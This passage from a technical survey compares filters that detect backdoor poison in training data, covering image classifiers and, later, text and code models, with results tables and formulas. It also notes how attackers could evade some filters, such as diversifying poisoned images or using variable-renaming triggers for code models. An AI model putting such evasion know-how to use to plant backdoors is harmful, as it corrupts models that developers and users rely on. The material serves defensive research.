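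Meta-Sift's networks also train on suspect data, but their task is easier than a filter's because they only have to find some examples that are certainly clean. In tests of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including attacks that only changed labels, all 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected were clean every time. In a new patch test, the frequency filter found 88.5% of the poison with a Meta-Sift selection, compared with 89.3% with a verified clean set and 44.9% with a random selection.

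Larger selections were less reliable. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had changed only labels, but its precision against Narcissus began to fall after about 2,000.

The twelve attacks also did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, whose cover examples could be a particular problem. A yield sign with a sticker and the label "yield" might be chosen for the clean set, because a network trained on clean data would probably classify it correctly. If Confusion Training then gave the image random labels, this would weaken the link between the sticker and the target class, which the filter needs to preserve.

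## Measuring examples against a small verified set

A defender with a trustworthy reference set can also compare each suspect image with it directly. SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), the filter by Yang and colleagues, approximates the representation of each training image with a mixture of the representations of verified images that have the same label. Whatever the mixture can't reproduce may be a trace of the trigger. SCAn and Beatrix reduce their verified images to fixed statistics, while SCR computes a new mixture for each training image.

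### Rebuilding each representation

Let $h_i$ be the representation of a training image and $h_j^r$ that of verified image $j$ in the same class. SCR finds the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^r\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

The constraints allow only weighted averages of verified images, and $\lambda$ penalizes relying on just a few of them. The residual $r_i$ is the difference between the actual and rebuilt representations.

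Suppose the verified images of a class lie close to the line from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and the trigger moves an image upward by 2:

| Image | Representation | Rebuilt | Residual | Length of residual | Upward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | (3, 0.1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unusual clean | (7, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Poisoned A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
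| Poisoned B | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The unusual clean image has the longest residual because no verified image resembles it. The two poisoned images differ from each other, but their residuals are the same. SCR therefore looks for a direction that many residuals share.

### From a shared shift to a filter

For each class $c$, SCR models the residuals as a mixture of two Gaussian groups, one centered at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u_c$:

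$$p(r\mid c)=(1-\pi_c)\,\mathcal{N}(r;0,I)+\pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(r;u_c,I)$$

SCR estimates the shift and the size $\pi_c$ of the shifted group by expectation-maximization, which SCAn also uses for its covariance matrices. This produces some shift for every class, so SCR compares the shifts' strengths $U_c=\lVert u_c\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. It examines a class further only if $U_c$ exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.

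Within such a class, the outlier score of an image is the part of its residual that points along the shift. To set a threshold, SCR rebuilds each verified image from the others in its class and scores it in the same way. If the $m$ scores have mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the threshold is

$$\tau_c=\bar s+t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{m}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2.46 for 30 images. This should flag about 1% of clean images. In the example, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a threshold of 0.50, so SCR removes both poisoned images and keeps the others.

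### What each step contributes

Yang and colleagues replaced one part of SCR at a time. The table shows average detection rates, with false removal rates in brackets:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% (2.0%) | 99.9% (0.4%) | 99.8% (0.2%) |
| Subtract the class mean instead | 90.5% (0.6%) | 77.5% (0.0%) | 44.4% (0.0%) |
| Subtract the nearest verified image | 18.1% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
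| Score by length of residual | 70.2% (0.7%) | 16.0% (0.0%) | 25.5% (0.0%) |
| No comparison between classes | 99.8% (47.1%) | 99.9% (56.2%) | 99.8% (63.0%) |

When the filter used only the nearest verified image, it removed nothing from two datasets, so the comparison cannot have flagged any class in them. A single image probably leaves too much ordinary variation in the residuals for the poisoned class to stand out.

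SCR depends heavily on choosing the right class, as the last row shows. Without that step, it discards about half of the clean data, although its threshold should flag only about 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the shift to the suspect images, so it can pick up accidental patterns that the verified images don't share.

### Nine filters on the same attacks

The main comparison covers twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where three clean-label attacks were too weak to include. Filters that need verified images received 30 per class. One of the attacks, BAAT, is a clean-label attack that uses an attribute of the image's content as its trigger. SAM-Beatrix is a version of Beatrix with a training method meant to strengthen the activations caused by a backdoor. The table gives detection rates for four attacks on CIFAR-10 and averages over all attacks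 on each dataset:

| Filter | Patch | Adaptive-Blend | TaCT | BAAT | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-100 average | Tiny ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100% | 90.4% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
| SCAn | wrong class | wrong class | wrong class | wrong class | 40.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| Beatrix | 62.4% | 40.8% | 46.5% | 89.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% |
| FLARE | 7.0% | 1.0% | 88.1% | 0% | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |
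| AGPD | 70.8% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 0% | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| Confusion Training | 95.2% | 0% | 82.7% | 100% | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| SPECTRE | 94.8% | 83.4% | 91.8% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6% | 64.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| SCR | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Every filter except SCR found less than 80% of the poison in at least one attack on each dataset. SCR also removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. After SCR filtering and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on each dataset.

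SPECTRE's averages hide its failure when poisoned images outnumber clean ones in a class. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so a dirty-label attack on 1% of the whole set adds 1,000 poisoned images to a class with 500 clean ones. In the patch attack, SPECTRE removed 508 poisoned images and about 492 clean ones, nearly all the clean images in the class, because the clean images had become the outliers. SCR found all 1,000 poisoned images because it uses its verified set to identify the normal group, even when that group is the minority.

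The comparison lists SPECTRE's false removal rate as 32.90% for COMBAT, a clean-label attack with 2,500 poisoned images, but this is probably a misprint for 3.29%. In ten of the other eleven CIFAR-10 tests, SPECTRE's rates are consistent with removing exactly as many images as the attacker poisoned, which for COMBAT would give 3.29%. Correcting the figure lowers SPECTRE's average false removal rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% to 0.6%, below SCR's 2.0%.

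### Contaminated references and multiple targets

SCR depends on its verified images being clean. Suppose one of the 30 in the earlier example is a poisoned image at (2, 2). SCR can use it to rebuild other poisoned images, which lowers the scores of A and B from 2 to 0.5. That image also has a high score, which raises the threshold from 0.50 to about 1.1, so A and B both pass.

The number of verified images grows with the number of classes. Thirty per class means 300 for CIFAR-10, but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of its training set. The full ImageNet dataset would require 30,000. Yang and colleagues found that detection improved little beyond about 30 images per class and was worse with very small sets. They tested only small images, so their results don't show whether 30 would be enough for more varied photographs.

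SCR also assumes a single target class. If an attacker poisons most classes, the median shift rises and the poisoned classes may not stand out. An attacker who knows about SCR could try to make the poisoned images shift in many different directions, because the model allows only one shift per class.

### Verified examples of poison

SAGE, the filter by Han and colleagues, needs fewer verified images because it includes some poisoned ones. For CIFAR-10 it uses 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. It gets its representations from a network trained only on CIFAR-100, so the suspect data can't influence them.

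SAGE compares each training image with the verified ones by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two representations. With $g_j=1$ for a verified poisoned image and $g_j=0$ for a clean one, the outlier score is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the representations and $\tau$ determines how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 scores only 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, it must be closer to the two poisoned images than to the clean ones by $\ln(10)/\tau$. With $\tau$ at 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, that is a difference of about 0.18 in cosine similarity.

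On three clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and also removed about 270 to 510 clean ones. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. The nearest-neighbor filter found at most 219 poisoned images in the same tests. SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It reduced Narcissus's success rate to 13.1%, but the three versions of Wicked Oddities still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time.

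When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of balancing the classes, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before.

The figure of 22 also understates the work involved. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an expert who inspects random images must examine about 200 on average to find two poisoned ones, even if they miss none. Those two must also resemble the other poisoned images. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade SAGE by making the poisoned images more diverse, but they did not test this.

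### Every layer and no verified images

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) use no verified images and don't assume a single target class. They designed their filter partly for all-to-all attacks, which relabel each triggered image as the next class, and for untargeted attacks, which give triggered images random labels. In their plots, poisoned images separated from clean ones at different layers depending on the attack. With an all-to-all patch attack, for example, the separation was visible in early and middle layers but faded in later ones.

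FLARE therefore collects extreme activations from every hidden layer. It uses the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ that the network stores for normalizing its activations, and converts each activation $a$ to

$$\hat a=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Unusually high and unusually low activations both give small values. The printed formula omits the square, but the square is necessary to detect both. FLARE keeps the smallest value from each channel, combines these values across layers and compresses them to fewer dimensions.

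FLARE then divides the whole dataset into two clusters, rather than each class separately. To decide which cluster is poisoned, it measures how long each one holds together as the distance allowed between neighboring points shrinks. If a cluster appears at a distance of 2 and breaks up at 0.25, its stability is 1/0.25 − 1/2, or 3.5. A cluster that also appears at 2 but breaks up at 1 has a stability of 0.5. FLARE removes the more stable cluster, because images that share a trigger should form a tight group. Clean images also form tight groups by class in the last layers, so FLARE drops layers from the end until the larger cluster holds together.

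Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with 22 attacks. FLARE found at least 95.8% of the poisoned images for 21 of the attacks and 80.5% for the other, and it never removed more than 0.3% of the clean images.

### Why published results disagree

FLARE did far worse in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, where it found only 7.0% of the patch poison at a 1% poisoning rate. Hou and colleagues had tested rates down to 2%, so the lower rate may explain that result. It doesn't explain FLARE's result against invisible, image-specific triggers. At a 5% rate, FLARE found 0.9% of that poison and removed 49.7% of the clean images, which suggests that it chose the wrong cluster.

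A small change in settings can have a similar effect. When Hou and colleagues raised the stability threshold for dropping layers from 0.03 to 0.04, false removals in one clean-label attack rose from 0% to 33.9%. They also report a detection rate of 92.1% for Adaptive-Patch, but they used about 5,000 poisoned images, far more than the number at which that attack becomes easy to detect.

Results for SPECTRE on Adaptive-Blend also vary widely, even on the same dataset:

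| Test on CIFAR-10 | Weights in the network | Poisoned images | Images removed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, adaptive-poison study | 270,000 | 150 | 225 | 6.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, Confusion Training study | 11.2 million | 150 | about 1,100 | 90.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | about 11 million | 500 | 500 | 83.4% |

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. Their larger network and higher poisoning rate probably also helped. But SPECTRE could remove only 500 images, which left no margin for ranking a clean image too high. The three detection rates therefore measure different things.

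SCAn was designed to detect TaCT. On CIFAR-10, it found all of the TaCT poison with the small network but none with the larger one in the Confusion Training study. There it removed 1.6% of the clean images instead, so it must have picked the wrong classes. SCAn also missed the target class when Yang and colleagues used the larger type of network. Their smaller reference set may have contributed, but the earlier failure suggests that the network matters too.

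Confusion Training's results are harder to explain. It found 96.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poison in its designers' tests but none in Yang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues gave it 300 clean images instead of 2,000, but its designers had still found 92.7% of the poison with only 250. The later test also used more poison, which should have made the attack easier to detect. Confusion Training removed 5.6% of the clean images in that test, so it may have selected the wrong class.

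Results for Confusion Training on all-to-all attacks also conflict. Its designers report a detection rate of 86.6% with 1% of the data poisoned, while Hou and colleagues report 4.1% with 10% poisoned. The higher poisoning rate could explain the difference, since Pan and colleagues found that the method failed on large amounts of poisoned data.

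## Clean examples removed by mistake

A false removal rate of 1% sounds small, but it can still account for most of what a filter discards. Suppose a filter finds every poisoned example in a set of 50,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples removed | All examples removed | Clean share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 450 | 5,450 | 8% |
| 500 | 495 | 995 | 50% |
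| 50 | about 500 | about 550 | 91% |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100% |

If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate of the whole set, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false removal rate, the clean share of the removals is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)f}{(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon d}$$

The number of clean examples lost barely changes from row to row, but the benefit of filtering shrinks down the table. A defender who filters every dataset as a precaution may often face the case in the last row, where filtering helps least.

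### Losses concentrated in one class

If all 495 false removals in the second row come from one CIFAR-10 class, that class loses about a tenth of its clean images. In CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, the same number of removals could remove nearly a whole class.

SCR removes images only from classes that fail its screening test. Its average false removal rate of 0.43% on CIFAR-100 amounts to about 210 images, or two fifths of a class if it flags only the target class. Yang and colleagues retrained networks after SCR, after perfect removal of the poison, and after randomly removing as many images from each class as SCR did. The table shows accuracy on clean test images of the target class:

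| Dataset | Perfect removal | SCR | Random removal | Original clean dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 86.3% | 74.8% | 87.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.2% | 85.8% | 67.6% | 82.0% |

SCR fell 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points short of perfect removal, although overall accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. Random removal on Tiny ImageNet lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on the target class but by only 0.1 points overall, because that class is one of 200.

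The smaller gaps are uncertain. Tiny ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a gap of 2.4 points is about one image per attack. Perfect removal also did better than training on the original clean dataset. This may be because dirty-label attacks take images from other classes, which leaves the target class relatively large. Compared with the original dataset, SCR did slightly better on two datasets and slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

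A filter with a fixed removal rule discards data even when there is no poison. In tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures removed 15.0% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE, which discards images from only one class, removed 1.5%, and accuracy fell to 91.6%. Activation clustering and SCAn removed nothing. Qi and colleagues did not test removing 15% at random, so their results don't show whether the discarded images were more useful for training than average.

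### Why rare examples resemble poison

Suppose a class of 5,000 speed-limit signs includes 100 half-covered in snow, whose mean representation is eight standard deviations from that of the other signs. By the covariance formula, the snowy signs add 0.02 × 0.98 × 64, or about 1.25, to the variance in that direction. If they were replaced by 100 stop signs with stickers, mislabeled as speed-limit signs and with a mean representation at the same distance, the added variance would be the same. Spectral signatures would give either group high scores if the class varied most in that direction, and k-means could put either group in a small cluster.

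Other indicators of poisoning can fail in the same way. The snowy signs may have a high loss and isolated gradients. Their nearest neighbors may also be other kinds of snowy signs, so a vote among those neighbors would contradict their labels.

Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why losing such examples can reduce accuracy. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. In many datasets, a few subpopulations are common and many others are rare. When a subpopulation has only one training example, a network may have to memorize that example's label because the other examples don't reveal it.

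Memorizing an example's label helps if about one in $n$ future inputs will come from the same subpopulation, but is nearly useless if similar inputs will hardly ever appear again. A single example doesn't show which is the case, so an accurate network has to memorize both kinds.

Feldman proves that the expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of these single examples that the network gets wrong, where

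$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. In words, $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

In one example, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, failing to fit these examples lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A filter that removed 500 of them would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points, while removing 500 examples from the most common subpopulations would barely change it.

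Experiments support the basic idea. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorize some training examples that significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test examples. However, according to the survey *SoK* (2023), an example's influence on its own prediction doesn't distinguish these useful examples from mislabeled or useless ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

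### Water birds on land

There is little direct evidence of how poison filters affect subgroups. The closest test is in *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied EPIC, the filter that drops examples with isolated gradients, on two datasets with small subgroups. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, and about 1.2% of them show water birds on land. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the network classifies as blond or not blond, and 0.9% of them show blond men.

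EPIC removed the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, and much faster than the majority groups. The researchers compared it with a version that they prevented from removing any under-represented images. The table shows accuracy on whichever group the network classified worst, followed by overall accuracy:

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, small groups protected | Worst group, ordinary EPIC | Overall, small groups protected | Overall, ordinary EPIC |
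|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, dirty-label backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one subgroup | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, dirty-label backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell by 14.3 points while overall accuracy rose slightly. The Waterbirds results are less certain, because each is an average of three runs and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

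The experiments tested GEORGE, a method for improving accuracy on neglected groups, but not activation clustering or spectral signatures. Like activation clustering, GEORGE clusters the representations of each class. It treats the smallest cluster as a minority and gives it more weight in training. On poisoned Waterbirds data, that cluster contained 98.5% of the poison and 93.4% of the water birds on land, so a filter that deleted it would have removed nearly all of both.

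Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, mislabeled poison tends to have a higher loss than any genuine group. Suppose a network assigns the correct label an average probability of 0.95 on pictures of land birds on land. If an attacker labels some of these pictures as water birds, the network assigns that wrong label an average probability of only 0.05.

The researchers present this as an impossibility result for methods that give more weight to high-loss examples, because these methods would amplify the poison first. The result is more encouraging for a filter that removes high-loss examples, since it would rank the poison at the top. The filter would still have to stop before it began removing examples from the minority group.

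Filters that look for unusually low loss probably pose less of a threat to minorities, because rare examples are seldom easy to learn.

### RPP and unbalanced classes

Whole classes can also be rare. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps one CIFAR-10 class at full size and shrinks the other nine. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the large class has 5,000 images and each small class has 50. The attacker adds a trigger to images from the small classes and labels them as the large class.

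This imbalance makes the attack easier. On MNIST, with a 0.3% poisoning rate and a trigger of fixed strength, the attack success rate rose from 39.2% on balanced data to 100% at an imbalance ratio of 100 to 1.

Their filter, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), tests each image separately instead of looking for groups. It trains a network on the suspect data, adds random noise to the image $J$ times and measures how much the predicted probabilities $p$ change:

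$$s(x)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|$$

Here $k$ runs over the classes and $\epsilon_j$ is the noise. The method uses three noisy copies. If noise lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.95 to 0.40 in each copy, and no other class changes more, the score is 0.55. A drop from 0.99 to 0.96 gives a score of 0.03, which is more suspicious because a trigger usually still works under noise.

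Lin and colleagues compared RPP with twelve other filters, including SCALE-UP, which checks whether predictions stay the same when pixel values are multiplied. The table gives detection rates for a patch attack on CIFAR-10, with false removal rates in brackets:

| Filter | Balanced | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% (5.6%) | 29.7% (5.3%) | 0.1% (0.0%) |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% (2.8%) | 39.2% (0.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
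| Confusion Training | 93.9% (8.7%) | 0.0% (14.0%) | 0.0% (3.2%) |
| ASSET | 89.9% (17.8%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (3.3%) |
| SCALE-UP | 100% (19.3%) | 90.7% (45.3%) | 67.3% (54.1%) |
| RPP | 98.5% (5.9%) | 100% (9.2%) | 83.3% (14.3%) |

The researchers explain that large classes dominate the statistics most filters use. With SCALE-UP, the network is so biased toward the large class that its predictions for clean images are stable too.

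The amount of poison may matter as much as the imbalance. At the 0.3% rate used in several of the study's other tests, balanced CIFAR-10 would contain 150 poisoned images, while the 100-to-1 version would contain only about 16, among some 5,000 clean images of the target class. Filters that look for clusters often miss such a small share of poison in balanced data too.

RPP also gets worse as the imbalance grows. Its detection rate for Adaptive-Blend fell from 89.0% on balanced data to 69.2% at 100 to 1 and 41.5% at 200 to 1.

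### What RPP guarantees

RPP sets its threshold using the scores of verified clean images. With 100 of these images and a target false removal rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and RPP flags every image that scores at or below it. A new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks, so the chance of a false removal is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, with $n$ verified images, this chance is at most $\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

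This limit is an average over all the verified sets the defender might have drawn. Under the distribution given in the proof, about one in twenty verified sets of 100 examples would lead to a false removal rate above 10%.

In a check on held-out clean images, the share removed by mistake stayed below the 6% limit. In the main tests, it reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. One likely reason is that the network had trained on the images under inspection but not on the verified ones. The two sets' scores would then follow different distributions, and the guarantee would not apply.

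The limit also doesn't protect individual classes. When one class is 100 times the size of each of the other nine, those nine together make up about 8% of the data, so a filter could remove 6% of all images and still discard nearly three quarters of the images in those nine classes. RPP may avoid the most severe losses, because images that are hard for the network to classify tend to be sensitive to noise. But the study reports only overall false removal rates, and Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative verified images could cause uneven losses for under-represented groups.

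They also describe RPP as certified to detect a poisoned image whenever the size of its trigger $\delta$ satisfies

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \ge\ \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ the target-class probability with the trigger, $\bar p$ an upper limit on the chance that the network predicts the target class for a noisy copy without the trigger, $\zeta$ the detection threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. However, the proof establishes only the converse, that a poisoned image can score below the threshold only if its trigger is at least this large. It doesn't rule out a large trigger with a high score.

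### Ways to lose fewer clean examples

Screening for suspicious classes before removing any examples protects clean examples in the other classes. Without this step, SCR discards about half of the clean data. Screening doesn't protect clean examples in a flagged class, and a clean class with an unusual subgroup may be flagged by mistake. A separate RPP threshold for each class would give small classes more protection, but a 5% limit requires at least 19 verified images per class. At a class imbalance of 200 to 1, each small class has only 25 images in total.

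A person could also review the flagged images and restore the clean ones. With 500 poisoned images and 1% of clean images flagged by mistake, they would have to check 995 images. Annotators in the Meta-Sift study missed 11% of wrong labels. If reviewers missed poisoned images at that rate, they would put about 55 back, which could be enough to keep the backdoor working. Looking at a whole cluster at once should help, because a sticker that appears in every picture is easier to notice. Reviewers could relabel poisoned images instead of deleting them, but this only helps when they can identify the correct class.

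Down-weighting keeps suspicious examples but reduces their influence on training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on minority groups, and their results give indirect evidence that the weight of poisoned examples can greatly affect an attack's success. The method trains one network, finds the images that network misclassifies, and repeats them many times when training a second. On CelebA with 1% poison, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time when the method repeated the poisoned images 50 times, but only 0.3% when those images kept their normal weight. However, these networks trained for at most five epochs, and a network trained for longer might learn the trigger even from examples with little weight.

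If the defender knows which subgroup each example belongs to, the filter can compare each example only with others in its subgroup. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) does this for each sensitive subgroup of each class. It removes one suspicious set at a time, retrains the model and checks the result on clean validation data. The defender could also use subgroup labels to compare false removal rates between groups, much as *FairOD* (2020) compares the share of each group that an outlier detector flags.

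Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that any reference set a filter uses should include enough verified examples from every subgroup. A random set of 30 water birds from their data would contain only one or two on land. They did not test this remedy, and they note that collecting enough minority examples may be difficult.

In tests that combined EPIC with methods that give minorities more weight, making EPIC strict enough to stop the attack left too few minority images for those methods to help. When EPIC was more lenient, those methods amplified the remaining poison. *FR-Train* (2020) found a similar problem on criminal-justice and census records with deliberately wrong labels, where cleaning the data before applying a fairness method sometimes made both accuracy and fairness worse.

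## Filtering text, code and instruction-tuning data

Filters for text follow the same general procedure as those for images, but the defender first has to decide how to represent each text as a vector. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. A text classifier usually classifies a text from the vector of a special marker at its start. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, so it is the more natural choice.

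Triggers also take more forms. The film-review test of activation clustering used an odd signature as the trigger, but an attacker can also insert a rare word, add an ordinary sentence, or rewrite the text in a particular style or sentence structure. For example, the attacker could turn "The jokes fall flat and the film is dull" into "When the jokes fall flat, the film is dull" and use the opening clause as the trigger, so that no single word reveals it.

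A third difference is that training examples for models that write text have answers but no class labels, so the defender can't sort them by class before looking for outliers.

### CUBE and the largest cluster

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, designed a filter called CUBE for text classifiers. The defender fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the suspect data and records the hidden-state vectors from its final layer. A method called UMAP reduces these vectors to ten dimensions while trying to keep neighboring points together. HDBSCAN, a variant of the DBSCAN method that Telltale uses, then groups the examples into clusters. For each label, CUBE keeps only the largest cluster.

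HDBSCAN can return any number of clusters, which helps if the poison forms several groups. But if a clean class has several natural groups, filtering removes all but one of them.

The researchers tested CUBE on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, with 10% of the training set poisoned. They compared it with ONION, which deletes words that make a text harder for a language model to predict, and with perfect removal of the poison. The table shows attack success rates:

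| Trigger | No filter | ONION | CUBE | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 29.9% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 49.8% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Grammatical structure | 86.1% | 89.3% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Biblical style | 77.3% | 83.4% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The last column is well above zero because rewriting a review can mislead a classifier that has no backdoor. Rewriting can also change the review's meaning. On a similarity scale where 100 means no change, the rare-word reviews scored 93 and the biblical ones 59. CUBE's result for grammatical structure is therefore better than it looks, although it is still 13 percentage points above perfect removal.

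CUBE had mixed results on two further datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, it nearly matched perfect removal for three of the triggers, but the rare-word attack still succeeded 100% of the time. On news articles in four categories, it stopped all four attacks, but accuracy with the structure and style triggers was only about 87.5%, versus 91% after perfect removal. CUBE had probably discarded some clean groups, since a category such as sports covers many different subjects.

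*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses CUBE to find suspicious texts and then looks for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common among them. The study measures only the combined result of detection and repair, so it doesn't show how much poisoned data CUBE found.

### Unlikely wording in English and Hindi

A defender can also look for poison without representations by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. In tests by Cui and colleagues, inserting a meaningless rare word into reviews raised their average perplexity by 413 points. The fixed sentence lowered it by 142 and the grammatical rewriting by 167, so these poisoned reviews looked more normal than the originals.

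Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *BhashaGuard*, used a perplexity filter on Hindi text classifiers. They poisoned 10% of three small datasets with either an uncommon Hindi word or a natural sentence meaning "I bought last week". The filter removed every text whose perplexity exceeded the 95th percentile of a clean validation set. The researchers tried it with three language models:

| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | Llama 2 |
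|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Natural sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

These are average attack success rates over three datasets and three classifiers. The size of the drop is surprising because the triggers raised perplexity by only about 0.6 and 1.2 points on average. If the poisoned texts had nearly the same perplexities as clean ones, the filter would have caught only about 5% of them, too few to explain the drop. The experiments used a single random seed, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

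### Spectral signatures for code

Backdoor triggers for code models can be changes that don't affect what a program does. The simplest are fixed triggers, which add the same piece of unused code to every poisoned function, and grammatical triggers, which generate a different piece each time. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced adaptive triggers, which only rename variables. The attacker trains a small separate model and chooses names that push that model's output toward the attacker's answer. The names therefore vary between functions and already resemble features associated with that answer.

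The researchers tested these triggers on models that write a short summary of a function or predict its name. The spectral signatures filter, adapted for code, had these average detection rates:

| Task | Fixed | Grammatical | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing functions | 94.7% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| Predicting function names | 89.5% | 74.5% | 29.8% |

Three participants also had trouble with the adaptive triggers, finding only 4.5% of those in a sample, compared with 100% of the fixed triggers and 88.9% of the grammatical ones.

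The filter's settings may explain some failures. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 combinations of settings on nine attacks. They varied the number of top directions from 1 to 50, took representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed 10% or 15% of the data. The poisoned functions all had the same false summary, that the function loads safely from disk. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

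With the usual ten directions, filtering stopped all three attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. At higher rates, the results depended heavily on the settings:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
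| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

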